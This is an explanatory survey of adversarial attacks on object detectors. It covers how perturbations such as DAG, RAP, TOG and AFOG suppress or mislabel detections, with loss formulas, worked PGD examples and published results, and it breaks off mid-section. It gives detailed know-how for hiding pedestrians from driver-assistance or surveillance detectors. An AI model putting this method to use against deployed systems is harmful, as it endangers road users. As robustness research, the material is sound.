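# Adversarial attacks on object detectors: how small perturbations suppress detections and when they transfer

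## What does a detector compute, and when is a detection suppressed?

An object detector is a program that takes a photograph or video frame and returns a list of the objects in it. Today it is almost always a neural network. Each entry in the list has a rectangle called the box, a class label such as "person" or "stop sign", and a score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems rely on detectors to find pedestrians and road signs, and surveillance systems rely on them to find people. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image that makes the list wrong. Even a change too faint for a person to notice can leave the list empty.

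Researchers first found the effect in image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label. Work from 2013 showed that adding a visually imperceptible pattern to a photograph could make a classifier return a wrong label with high confidence. Four years later, Xie, Wang and colleagues extended the attack to detectors in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017). They observed that a detector of the time in effect ran a classifier on several hundred proposed boxes per image, and they designed their method, Dense Adversary Generation, to make all of those classifications wrong at once. They expected this to be hard because an image of K pixels contains on the order of K² possible boxes.

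### From pixels to boxes

The detector introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) first passes an image through a backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that slide small filters across the image. For a street photograph 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, with one pedestrian in it, the backbone produces a much coarser grid of features, about 60 positions by 40. Each position holds a few hundred numbers that summarise what lies around it.

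The receptive field is the part of the input image that can influence one output. For the two backbones that Ren and colleagues tried, it was 171 and 228 pixels across. A distant pedestrian may be 40 pixels wide, so the score of a box on that pedestrian also depends on the pavement and the wall behind, and an attacker can change those pixels too.

The network then considers nine template boxes, or anchors, at every grid position, one for each combination of three sizes and three shapes. This makes roughly 20,000 anchors for this photograph. For each anchor it computes an objectness score (an estimate that the box contains any object at all) and four corrections to the box's position and size. Most of these candidates are near-copies, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes boxes that overlap too much. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided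 by the area they cover together, which ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. Ren and colleagues set the limit at 0.7 at this stage, which left about 2,000 proposals, and at test time they passed on only the 300 or so with the highest scores.

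The second stage of the network takes the features under each proposal, computes a probability for every class plus one for "background", and corrects the box once more. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes two filters that modern detectors generally use to produce the final list. A confidence threshold removes candidates with low scores, so with a threshold of 0.5, a box that scores 0.49 is as absent from the output as one that scores 0.01. NMS removes candidates that overlap a better-scoring one, this time class by class.

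### One-stage detectors, transformers and face detectors

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector: it proposes regions first, then classifies them. One-stage detectors do both in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first YOLO, which divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Training pushes each box's confidence towards the IoU between that box and the real object, or towards zero where there is no object. The network multiplies this confidence by a class probability to get the final score. YOLOv3, which many attack studies use, also multiplies two factors, but the first is an objectness score. In both versions, a low value for either factor can suppress a detection.

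Detection transformers remove much of this machinery. DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), starts with a convolutional backbone, then fills 100 prediction slots in parallel through attention, which lets every slot draw on every other slot and on the whole image. Each slot returns a box with a class, or the class "no object". During training, an algorithm matches each real object to exactly one slot, so duplicates count as errors and the network learns to avoid them. DETR therefore needs no NMS. When Carion and colleagues applied NMS to the final output, accuracy fell slightly because NMS deleted correct boxes. DETR also has no separate objectness score. It misses an object when "no object" scores highest in every slot that might have detected it.

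A face detector has only one class. *Small Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2022) describes a YOLO model of this kind, whose only class is "drone". The class entry is 1 wherever there is an object, so the model only has to determine whether an object is present. The same is true of a face detector, so its score reduces to objectness and an attacker has no wrong label to target.

### What training optimises

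A detector gets its weights by training on images in which people have drawn and labelled the boxes. The training procedure computes a loss, a number that grows with the error, and adjusts the weights to shrink it. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write the loss of a typical modern detector as three terms. The classification loss is

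$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p_i(c_i)$$

where M is the set of candidates that match a real object, cᵢ is the true class of candidate i, and pᵢ(cᵢ) is the predicted probability of that class. The localisation loss compares the four numbers of the predicted box b (two for the centre, then width and height) with those of the true box t:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = \sum_{i \in M} \sum_{k=1}^{4} s(t_{ik} - b_{ik})$$

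The function s, known as smooth L1, turns a difference z into 0.5z² when |z| is below 1 and into |z| − 0.5 beyond that, so that one wildly wrong box does not dominate the sum. The objectness loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log q_i \;-\; \sum_{i \notin M} \log(1 - q_i)$$

with qᵢ as the objectness score of candidate i. The first sum covers the candidates that really contain an object, and the second covers all the others. For a candidate on the pedestrian, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30.

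The classification and localisation sums include only the candidates that match an object, while the objectness sum includes every candidate. In this formulation, only the objectness term trains the network to report nothing, so it is the natural target for an attacker who wants to suppress detections. The loss terms differ between detectors. The first YOLO uses squared errors throughout. DETR has only a classification term and a box term, and its "no object" class serves the same purpose as objectness. Because most of DETR's 100 slots are empty in any given image, Carion and colleagues cut that class's weight by a factor of ten.

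### The perturbation and its budget

Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image. Given an image x with correct labels y and a detector with weights θ, an adversarial example is x + δ, where the perturbation δ raises the loss while staying small:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\ \theta,\ y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

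The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change it makes to any single pixel value, and ε is the limit on that change. An attack that raises the whole loss can produce any kind of error. To cause a particular error, the attacker replaces y with the desired output, such as an empty list, and lowers the loss instead.

A common budget is ε = 8/255. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all the values at once, and a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels has 562,500 of them. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a family of attacks on real-time detectors, sets ε to 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded.

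Perturbation budgets from different papers are not always comparable. Winter and colleagues found one attack whose ε strictly limited the change in the finished image, another whose ε limited each step of the computation but not the total change, and a third that produced changes of 7 with ε set to 5. L∞ is also a weak indicator of how visible a pattern is, so they prefer LPIPS for that purpose, a learned measure of how different two images look.

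What the attacker can achieve within the budget depends on his access to the detector. In a white-box attack, he has its architecture, weights and gradients. The gradients show how changing each pixel would change the loss. In a black-box attack, he has neither weights nor gradients, though he may be able to submit images and see the resulting boxes. He therefore usually computes the perturbation on a detector he does have, called the surrogate, and then tries it on the one he wants to attack, called the victim. Winter and colleagues call an attack grey-box when the attacker has partial information, such as the architecture or the victim's loss value for each image he submits.

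Papers use these labels loosely. For example, Chow and colleagues computed a universal perturbation (one fixed pattern for all images) on the victim itself, which is white-box by the definitions above. They call the perturbation black-box because adding the finished pattern to a new image requires no further access.

### How a box disappears

Suppose the pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and three candidate boxes overlap it. All three have the correct width and start at the top of the head, but A is 180 pixels high, B is 150 and C is 96. The confidence threshold and the IoU limit for NMS are both 0.5. The scores in this example are invented.

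| Candidate | IoU with the pedestrian | Score, clean image | Score, all lowered | Score, C raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

On the clean image, box A has the top score. Its IoU is 0.83 with B and 0.53 with C, so NMS deletes both, and the output contains one good box.

Now a perturbation lowers A's objectness from 0.90 to 0.60 and its class probability from 0.80 to 0.78, so their product falls from 0.72 to 0.47. "Person" is still the most probable class and the box has not moved, but the detector discards A because its score is below the threshold. B and C also fall below the threshold, so the output is empty. If the perturbation had lowered only A, the detector would have output B instead, a usable detection with a score of 0.66. To hide an object, an attacker therefore has to push every decent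 candidate on it below the threshold. Xie and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with Faster R-CNN, where their perturbation changed which boxes the first stage proposed and the network could still classify the new ones correctly. The threshold matters just as much. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector would have kept A at 0.47 and still detected the pedestrian.

The last column shows a different failure. The perturbation leaves the scores of A and B unchanged but raises the score of C, the poor box that covers only the head and chest, to 0.80. NMS now processes C first and deletes A and B because they overlap it. An evaluation that requires an IoU of 0.5 would count the pedestrian as missed and C as a false detection, even though a box still appears on the pedestrian's upper body. According to Winter and colleagues, a published method called ShiftAttack exploits this weakness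 by boosting the confidence of badly placed boxes until they displace better ones.

### Four outcomes and one accuracy score

Chow and colleagues classify attacks by the error they are meant to cause. A vanishing attack is meant to leave objects undetected. A mislabelling attack keeps the boxes but changes their classes, for example from stop sign to umbrella. A fabrication attack fills the output with nonexistent objects. Some methods do this by shrinking the boxes until they no longer overlap, so that NMS does not delete them. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, and its effect is usually a mix of the other three.

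Most studies measure an attack's success with a single number, mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled object exceeds a set threshold. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects the detector found. Computing both while going down the list of detections, from highest score to lowest, gives a precision for each level of recall. The average of these precisions is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes.

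The IoU threshold greatly affects the mAP score. Winter and colleagues use 0.5, whereas *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines mAP as an average over several thresholds. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the same DETR model scores 62.4 at a threshold of 0.5 and 42.0 when averaged over several.

A collapse in mAP shows that a detector's output has become bad, but not that any detections have vanished. The TOG attacks illustrate this, because Chow and colleagues ran all the variants on the same detector, YOLOv3, with white-box access. On PASCAL VOC, a 20-class benchmark conventionally scored at an IoU of 0.5, clean mAP was 83.43%. The vanishing attack reduced it to 0.31%, fabrication to 1.41%, and mislabelling to 4.58% or 1.73%, depending on how the attack chose the wrong label. These are early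 results, and the damage was smaller when Winter and colleagues reran the attacks on TOG's own version of YOLOv3. From a clean mAP of 78.72%, vanishing left 17.22% and the two mislabelling variants left 20.53% and 16.44%. In both sets of results, the mAP figures alone are not enough to identify which attack hid the objects.

Winter and colleagues therefore add a class-blind score, computed like mAP but with all classes merged into one. Under EBAD, a mislabelling attack, YOLOv3's mAP fell from 75.8% to about 19%, a relative drop of 74.5%. The class-blind score fell from 79.6% to about 64%, a relative drop of only 19.5%. Most of the objects were still detected, but with the wrong class. A face detector has only one class, so the two scores are the same and mislabelling cannot be mistaken for suppression.

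Even the class-blind score does not measure vanishing alone, because it falls both when missing boxes lower recall and when false boxes lower precision. OSFD, an untargeted attack, cut YOLOv3's class-blind score by 93.5%, to around 5%. Yet for about a quarter of the labelled objects, compared with 86% on clean images, the highest-scoring box in the right place still had the right class. Those objects had not vanished, so some of the drop must have come from spurious boxes that outranked the real ones.

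mAP can also err in the other direction. It depends on the order of the scores, not on their size. If a perturbation multiplied every score by 0.6, the order would stay the same and so would mAP, provided the evaluation keeps low-scoring boxes. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would meanwhile lose every object whose clean score was below 0.83. Carion and colleagues took advantage of the same property when they scored DETR: they gained 2 points by putting back boxes from slots whose most probable class was "no object", boxes that a working system would normally have dropped.

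Chow and colleagues' *Adversarial Lens* paper defines a success rate that measures vanishing attacks more directly. It is the share of objects detected in the clean images that no box covers after the perturbation is added. The rate is meaningful only for a stated confidence threshold, since the same perturbation can hide a pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3.

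## How is a perturbation that hides objects computed?

An attacker with white-box access first chooses a target output, usually an empty list of detections. The attacker runs the detector on the image, computes a loss that measures how far the output is from the target, and calculates the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value. The attacker then changes the image slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats these steps. Ten rounds are typical today, though some older methods ran for 150 or more.

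The main published methods share this loop but differ in the part of the detector that their loss acts on. Xie and colleagues attacked the class scores in Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). A year later, Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) attacked the first stage of two-stage detectors in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, with a method now usually called RAP. Chow and colleagues gave TOG a separate loss for each kind of error. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) designed AFOG for detection transformers in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. In August 2026, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues added an attack on the attention layers themselves in *Corrupting Attention*.

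| Method | Part of the detector it attacks | What the perturbation pushes towards |
|---|---|---|
| DAG | Class scores of the proposals | A wrong class for every proposal |
| RAP | Region proposal network (first stage) | Low objectness and misplaced boxes |
| TOG, vanishing version | Objectness scores of all candidates | Zero for every candidate |
| AFOG | Box and class outputs | Any output unlike the clean one, with a learned map of where to perturb |
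| Attention corruption | Attention weights inside a detection transformer | Weights that no longer follow the objects |

### One step of projected gradient descent

TOG, AFOG and the attention attack all use projected gradient descent (PGD), and the two older methods use close relatives of it. Each round of PGD computes a gradient, takes a step of fixed size, and then projects the result back into the perturbation budget. Jayasundara and colleagues write the update as

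$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left[\delta_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta\, \mathcal{L}(x+\delta_k)\right)\right]$$

where δₖ is the perturbation after k rounds, α is the step size, and Π cuts every entry back to the range from −ε to ε. They start from random noise inside the budget, set α to 2/255 and stop after ten rounds.

Suppose a detector gives a candidate box on a pedestrian an objectness score q of 0.9. The loss −log(1 − q) is zero when the score is zero and grows as the score rises, reaching 2.30 at a score of 0.9. The network computes q from a raw number z, called a logit, with the formula q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps q between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 corresponds to z = 2.20. The slope of this loss with respect to z is q, so lowering z by a small amount lowers the loss by about 0.9 times that amount. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training,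 then works back through the layers to find the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value.

Now suppose that the photograph has 562,500 values, and that raising any one of them by one level on the 0–255 scale moves the logit z by 0.000002, up for some values and down for others. (These sensitivities are invented.) The sign function keeps only the direction of each effect. With α at 2/255, the attacker lowers by two levels each value that pushes z up, and raises by two levels each value that pushes z down. Together, these changes lower z by 562,500 × 2 × 0.000002 = 2.25, from 2.20 to −0.05. The score falls from 0.90 to 0.49, just below a threshold of 0.5, although no value has changed by more than two levels.

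Random noise of the same size would typically move z by only about 0.003, because the effects of random signs nearly cancel. Random noise also had little effect in experiments by Jayasundara and colleagues. At the full budget of 8/255, it lowered the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.1 to 39.9, while their optimised perturbations lowered it to below 3.

The calculation assumes that the sensitivities stay the same while the image changes. In a real network they shift, so the attacker takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The projection keeps the accumulated change within the budget. For example, a red value of 120 that rises by two levels in each of five rounds would reach 130, but a budget of 8/255 allows no more than 128, so the projection resets it to 128. A further clip keeps every value between 0 and 255. With these settings, a value can reach the edge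 of its budget in four or five rounds, after which it moves only if its gradient changes sign.

A real detector has thousands of candidate boxes, and the attacker sums the loss over all of them. The slope of each candidate's loss equals its score, so a box at 0.9 counts nine times as much as a box at 0.1. The most confident boxes therefore largely determine the direction of the early steps. This helps the attacker, who must push every decent candidate on an object below the threshold.

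### Dense Adversary Generation

DAG has to make the detector misclassify every proposal, including new ones that appear once the image has changed. Xie and colleagues handled these by raising the IoU threshold for NMS from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the perturbation. NMS then discarded far fewer near-duplicate boxes, and the average number of proposals rose from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. As a result, most boxes the detector might propose on the perturbed image were within a few pixels of one the attack had already targeted.

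From these proposals DAG keeps the ones that overlap a labelled object with an IoU above 0.1 and give its true class a score above 0.1. It then shuffles the class list once per image, so that every dog in one picture might become a train, for example. With lₙ as the true class of proposal tₙ, l′ₙ as the wrong one, and f as the score of a class before the network converts the scores to probabilities, the loss is

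$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n}\left[f_{l_n}(x, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x, t_n)\right]$$

Lowering this sum pushes the right class down and the chosen wrong class up.

In each round, DAG computes the gradient only for the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly. It leaves out misclassified proposals but includes them again if a later step restores their correct labels. This saves computation and concentrates the perturbation on the remaining proposals. The algorithm scales the gradient so that the largest change to any pixel value is half a level, adds the result to the image, and repeats until no proposal is classified correctly or 150 rounds have passed. It needed an average of 47 rounds with ZFNet as the backbone and 41 with VGG-16 (both are early convolutional networks). On fewer than 1% of images, it reached the 150-round limit with some proposals still classified correctly.

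Unlike PGD, DAG does not take the sign of the gradient, so pixel values with small gradients barely move. It also omits PGD's projection step, so only the number of rounds limits the total change. In practice the changes stayed very small, averaging less than one intensity level per pixel.

On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, conventionally scored at an IoU of 0.5, the perturbations cut the attacked model's mAP from 58.70% to 3.61% with ZFNet and from 69.14% to 5.92% with VGG-16. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the ZFNet perturbation before adding it, mAP was 58.33%, so the perturbation's effect depended on the arrangement of the changes and hardly at all on their size.

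As Xie and colleagues tested it, DAG mostly mislabels objects rather than hiding them, so these figures do not show that the objects vanished. DAG draws its wrong labels from the 19 other object classes and "background", so only about one class in twenty becomes background and the rest get another object's name. An attacker could make DAG hide objects by always choosing background as the wrong label.

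The researchers also tested the perturbations on models that had not been used to compute them. Some of the detectors in the table were trained on only the 2007 images, and others on both the 2007 and 2012 images. R-FCN is another two-stage detector, used here with a much deeper backbone, ResNet-101. A segmentation network labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

| Surrogate | Victim | Clean mAP (%) | Attacked mAP (%) | Relative drop |
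|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, 2007 | ZFNet, 2007 + 2012 | 61.07 | 22.15 | 64% |
| VGG-16, 2007 | VGG-16, 2007 + 2012 | 72.07 | 48.05 | 33% |
| Segmentation network with VGG-16 | VGG-16, 2007 | 68.88 | 56.33 | 18% |
| ZFNet, 2007 | VGG-16, 2007 | 69.14 | 66.01 | 5% |
| ZFNet, 2007 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 78.06 | 75.87 | 3% |
| ZFNet and VGG-16, both 2007 + 2012, added together | R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 78.06 | 67.25 | 14% |

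The attack weakened when the training data changed and lost nearly all its effect when the backbone changed. The segmentation result is the clearest evidence, because perturbations computed on a segmentation network damaged the VGG-16 detector more than those computed on a ZFNet detector, despite the difference in task. Xie and colleagues concluded that a perturbation is closely tied to the network's architecture. They also found that perturbations from different backbones interfere little with each other, so an attacker can add them together. The sum reduced R-FCN's score by 11 points, compared with 3 and 5 points for its two components alone, but the detector still kept 86% of its accuracy.

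### Robust Adversarial Perturbation

Li and colleagues reasoned that many two-stage detectors have different second stages but rely on a few standard region proposal networks. If the first stage proposes no useful regions, the second has nothing useful to classify, whatever its design. RAP therefore targets the region proposal network and ignores the final classes.

Let P be the set of positive proposals, meaning those whose IoU with a labelled object exceeds 0.1 and whose objectness score sⱼ exceeds 0.4. Each proposal also has four predicted corrections dⱼ, which shift and resize its anchor. RAP lowers the sum of a label loss and a shape loss:

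$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j \in P} \log s_j \;+\; \sum_{j \in P} \lVert d_j - \tau \rVert^2$$

The label loss reduces the objectness score of each positive proposal. The shape loss pulls the four box corrections towards τ, which Li and colleagues set to a very large value, 100,000, for each correction. A proposal that keeps its high score should therefore end up with a box far from the object.

The shape loss has a much steeper slope than the label loss. The label loss's slope with respect to the logit is 1 − sⱼ, which is at most 0.6 because every positive proposal scores above 0.4. The shape loss's slope with respect to each correction is about 200,000. If the published settings are taken at face value, the shape loss would determine the direction of nearly every step, so RAP would work mainly by misplacing boxes and only incidentally by lowering their scores. The label loss on its own would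 also be poorly suited to hiding confident detections. At a score of 0.9 its slope is only 0.1, whereas the loss in the worked example above has a slope of 0.9 there and is steepest at the highest scores.

Each round scales the whole gradient to a fixed length, subtracts it from the image and clips the values to the range from 0 to 255. The algorithm stops after 210 rounds, or earlier if no positive proposal remains or the image becomes too distorted. RAP measures distortion by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of the average squared change, and requires at least 30 decibels. At that limit, a pixel value typically changes by about eight levels, although individual pixels may change by more. In the experiments every run lasted all 210 rounds, so the attack never removed all the first stage's positive proposals before the last rounds.

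On 3,000 COCO images, the attack still reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 59.2% to 5.1% at an IoU of 0.5, and from 47.3% to 3.1% at 0.7. Detectors with deeper backbones lost somewhat less accuracy: at an IoU of 0.5, ResNet-50 fell from 59.5% to 10.5% and ResNet-152 from 64.8% to 17.3%. Gaussian noise lowered mAP by less than one point on every detector.

The perturbations transferred only weakly to R-FCN in the paper's black-box test, which used no gradients from that network, although the method was meant to work on any two-stage detector. The best perturbation from a single network reduced R-FCN's mAP at 0.5 from 60.1% to 52.0%. Li and colleagues then added the perturbations from five networks, each at half strength, which reduced it to 47.0%. The combined perturbation was less effective on the networks it came from than the perturbations computed for them individually.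 It left Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 at 37.5%, compared with 5.1% for the perturbation computed on that network alone.

### TOG and the vanishing loss

DAG and RAP both depend on proposals, so neither can directly attack a one-stage detector such as YOLO. TOG uses the detector's own training loss, which every detector has, and changes the target. For a vanishing attack the target is an empty list. No candidate then matches an object, so YOLOv3's localisation and class terms disappear and only the objectness term remains:

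$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vanish}}(x') = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} \log(1 - q_i)$$

Here S is the number of candidates and qᵢ is the objectness score of candidate i. This is the loss from the worked example, summed over the whole image. YOLOv3 multiplies the term by a constant during training, but the constant doesn't affect the attack because the sign function discards it.

The other versions of TOG need only small changes. In Chow and colleagues' *Adversarial Lens* formulation, fabrication raises the sum that vanishing lowers, so their first steps from the clean image are exact opposites. Mislabelling lowers the full loss, which includes objectness, localisation and class terms, against a list with the correct boxes and wrong classes. The untargeted version raises the full loss against the correct list.

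TOG starts from the clean image and takes at most ten steps of 0.008 within a budget of 0.031, stopping early if the attack succeeds. Computing a vanishing perturbation for a small YOLOv3 took 0.37 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 SUPER GPU. An attacker who needs more speed can train a generator network to produce perturbations in a single pass. Chow and colleagues also reported that the vanishing attack cut the mAP of SSD, another early one-stage detector, from 78.09% to 5.58% on PASCAL VOC. A version of SSD that takes larger images fell from 79.83% to 9.90%. Mislabelling towards the least likely class lowered mAP further, to below 1% on both versions.

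### Why the untargeted attack lowers mAP more

Nguyen and colleagues independently tested TOG on the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017. They rewrote the attack for a different software library and gave it an L∞ budget of 10/255, slightly larger than the original budget. Their clean score for Faster R-CNN, 58.1%, is close to the 59.5% that Li and colleagues measured at an IoU of 0.5 with the same backbone, so Nguyen and colleagues probably used that threshold too. The table shows relative drops in mAP after one and ten iterations, calculated from their published values.

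| TOG version | Faster R-CNN, 1 iteration | Faster R-CNN, 10 iterations | YOLOv3, 1 iteration | YOLOv3, 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 16.9% | 55.6% | 14.8% | 58.9% |
| Vanishing | 22.9% | 30.8% | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Fabrication | 11.5% | 22.5% | 13.6% | 27.5% |

Two of the paper's percentage drops do not match its mAP values, though neither error changes the ranking. The paper reports a 60.22% drop for the untargeted attack on YOLOv3, but a fall from 52.8 to 21.7 is 58.9%. It reports 14.77% for fabrication on Faster R-CNN, but a fall from 58.1 to 45.0 is 22.5%.

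After ten iterations, the untargeted attack cut Faster R-CNN's mAP by 55.59% and the vanishing attack cut it by 30.80%. This difference does not show that the untargeted attack hid more objects, because mAP also falls for other errors. The untargeted attack's loss contains all three terms, so it produces wrong classes, displaced boxes and false detections as well as misses, while a successful vanishing attack produces only misses.

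Two attacks that hide the same objects can lower average precision by different amounts, as an invented example shows. A detector finds all ten pedestrians in a set of images with no false alarms, for an average precision of 1.0. A vanishing attack hides three of them. The remaining seven detections are all correct, so average precision falls to 0.7. An untargeted attack hides the same three but also adds seven false boxes, one ranked just above each correct detection. Precision is now 0.5 at every correct detection, so average precision falls to 0.35.

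mAP also misses some of the hiding that a vanishing attack does, because it ignores a fall in scores that leaves their order unchanged. Faster R-CNN adds a complication of its own. Its first stage passes on the highest-ranked proposals however low their objectness is, so lowering all of them together need not remove any. If the rewritten attack acted on the objectness scores of that stage, many pedestrians would have gone through to the second stage unharmed.

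The results after a single iteration are consistent with this. The vanishing attack was ahead on both detectors at that point, which makes sense if its one step only lowers objectness while the untargeted step has to change three loss terms at once. On Faster R-CNN, the next nine iterations added 8 percentage points to the vanishing attack and 39 to the untargeted one. The vanishing attack probably gained less because its loss has a lower bound, which it nearly reaches once the scores are near zero, whereas the untargeted loss can keep growing as the attack finds new errors to cause.

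None of this explains why the test results differ from the original ones. Chow and colleagues reported that vanishing reduced YOLOv3's score on COCO from 54.89% to 0.51%, with a smaller budget and the same number of iterations. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the score after the attack was still 32.1%. They caution that they reconstructed the algorithm from its published description and that their results may differ as a result. The models and software also differed, so the test does not refute the original figures, but it shows how much a white-box result can depend on the implementation.

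### AFOG and its learned map

PGD moves every pixel value by the same amount, whether the detector is sensitive to it or not. AFOG adds a second array of the same kind, which scales the perturbation up in some places and down in others. Yahn and colleagues call it an attention map, but it belongs to the attack and has nothing to do with the attention layers of the detector. With P as the perturbation, A as the map and ⊙ as multiplication pixel by pixel, the adversarial image is

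$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x + A \odot P\right)$$

The map starts at 1 everywhere, and P starts as random noise within the budget. If P changes a pixel value by 4 levels and the map has grown to 1.5 at that point, the image changes by 6 levels. If the map has grown to 3, the product is 12, and the projection cuts it to the budget's limit of 8. The map can therefore redistribute the perturbation only within the budget.

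Each of the ten rounds updates both arrays:

$$A \leftarrow A + \alpha_A\,\mathrm{norm}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}\right), \qquad P \leftarrow P + \alpha_P\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P}\right)$$

The function norm rescales the gradient but, unlike sign, keeps the differences in its magnitude between pixels. By the chain rule, and ignoring the projection, the gradient for A at each pixel is the gradient for that pixel's value times the current value of P. The map A therefore grows where P already moves the pixel in a direction that helps the attack, and shrinks where P moves it in the opposite direction.

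These equations add the gradient, but the pseudocode in the same paper subtracts it. Addition is correct for the loss as Yahn and colleagues describe it, because they write that the attack maximises this loss, which grows as the output moves away from the detections on the clean image. The vanishing version, AFOG-V, confirms this, since its loss is the negative of the detection loss against an empty list. To make the detector report nothing, the attacker has to minimise the detection loss, which means maximising its negative by adding the gradient. Subtraction would drive the detector to report more objects. It would be correct only for a loss that shrinks as the attack succeeds.

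Yahn and colleagues attacked twelve detection transformers on 5,000 COCO images, using a perturbation budget of 0.031 (8/255) and ten iterations. The mAP values are COCO's average over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Several of the detectors use DINO, a successor to DETR that accepts many backbones.

| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | AFOG-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
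| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 |

EVA has over a billion parameters, 26 times as many as DETR, and neither its size nor its higher clean accuracy protected it. The main difficulty for the attacker was the time needed, which rose from about 1.5 seconds per image on DETR to 54 seconds on EVA.

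The vanishing version left a lower mAP than the general one on eleven of the twelve detectors, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite for TOG. This is probably because the two losses act on different outputs. The general AFOG loss covers the objects that the detector found in the clean image with a score above 0.5. When the attack suppresses the slot that detected an object, another of the transformer's many slots may detect it instead, much as a surviving candidate can replace a suppressed box in an older detector. The vanishing version's empty target suppresses every slot at once. The large gaps for AlignDETR and DETA fit this explanation, though Yahn and colleagues did not test it.

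Yahn and colleagues also ran AFOG without the map, and found that including it lowered the remaining mAP by a relative 15.1% on average and 30.6% at best. The best case was a DINO detector with the InternImage backbone, where AFOG reduced mAP from 56.9 to 7.3. Without the map, mAP would have been about 10. Most of the drop therefore comes from ordinary PGD on the detection loss, and the learned map adds a smaller improvement.

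The map can also be wrong. In the failures Yahn and colleagues examined, the most common problem was that the detector still found the main subject of the picture, such as a person in the foreground. In one image, the map was weighted heavily toward a distant person at the edge, and the detector reported many false objects there while still finding the subject in the middle. In another, the map missed a fire hydrant. An attack can therefore produce a low average mAP and still fail on the object an attacker wants to hide.

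Against older detectors, AFOG has less of an advantage over earlier attacks. Yahn and colleagues report that Faster R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL VOC falls from 67.37% to 4.78% under RAP, 3.56% under DAG, 2.64% under TOG and 2.38% under AFOG, with the figures for the older methods taken from earlier publications. All four results are close to zero and the attacks' budgets differ, so the ranking means little. The attacks differ more clearly in speed, with DAG taking 8.0 seconds per image, RAP 4.0, AFOG 2.1 and TOG 1.7.

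### Attacking attention directly

Yahn and colleagues noticed that as AFOG attacked DETR, the detector's own attention gradually stopped corresponding to the objects. Jayasundara and colleagues optimize for this side effect directly, using a loss that contains no boxes, classes or scores.

For each position in the feature grid, the encoder of a detection transformer computes a logit for every other position. The softmax function turns these logits into weights that sum to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the features at all positions. For a position on a pedestrian's shoulder, much of the weight would normally go to the rest of the pedestrian.

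The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and keeps the detections that score above 0.5. For every grid position inside one of those boxes, it records the row of logits and constructs a corrupted version as a fixed target. PGD then changes the image to minimize the squared difference between the real logits and the target. The simplest version, dispersion, sets every target logit to zero. All positions then get equal weight, so the shoulder receives the same average of the whole image as every other position on an object. Another version, re-ranking, reverses the order of the logits in the target, so that the positions that had the most weight get the least.

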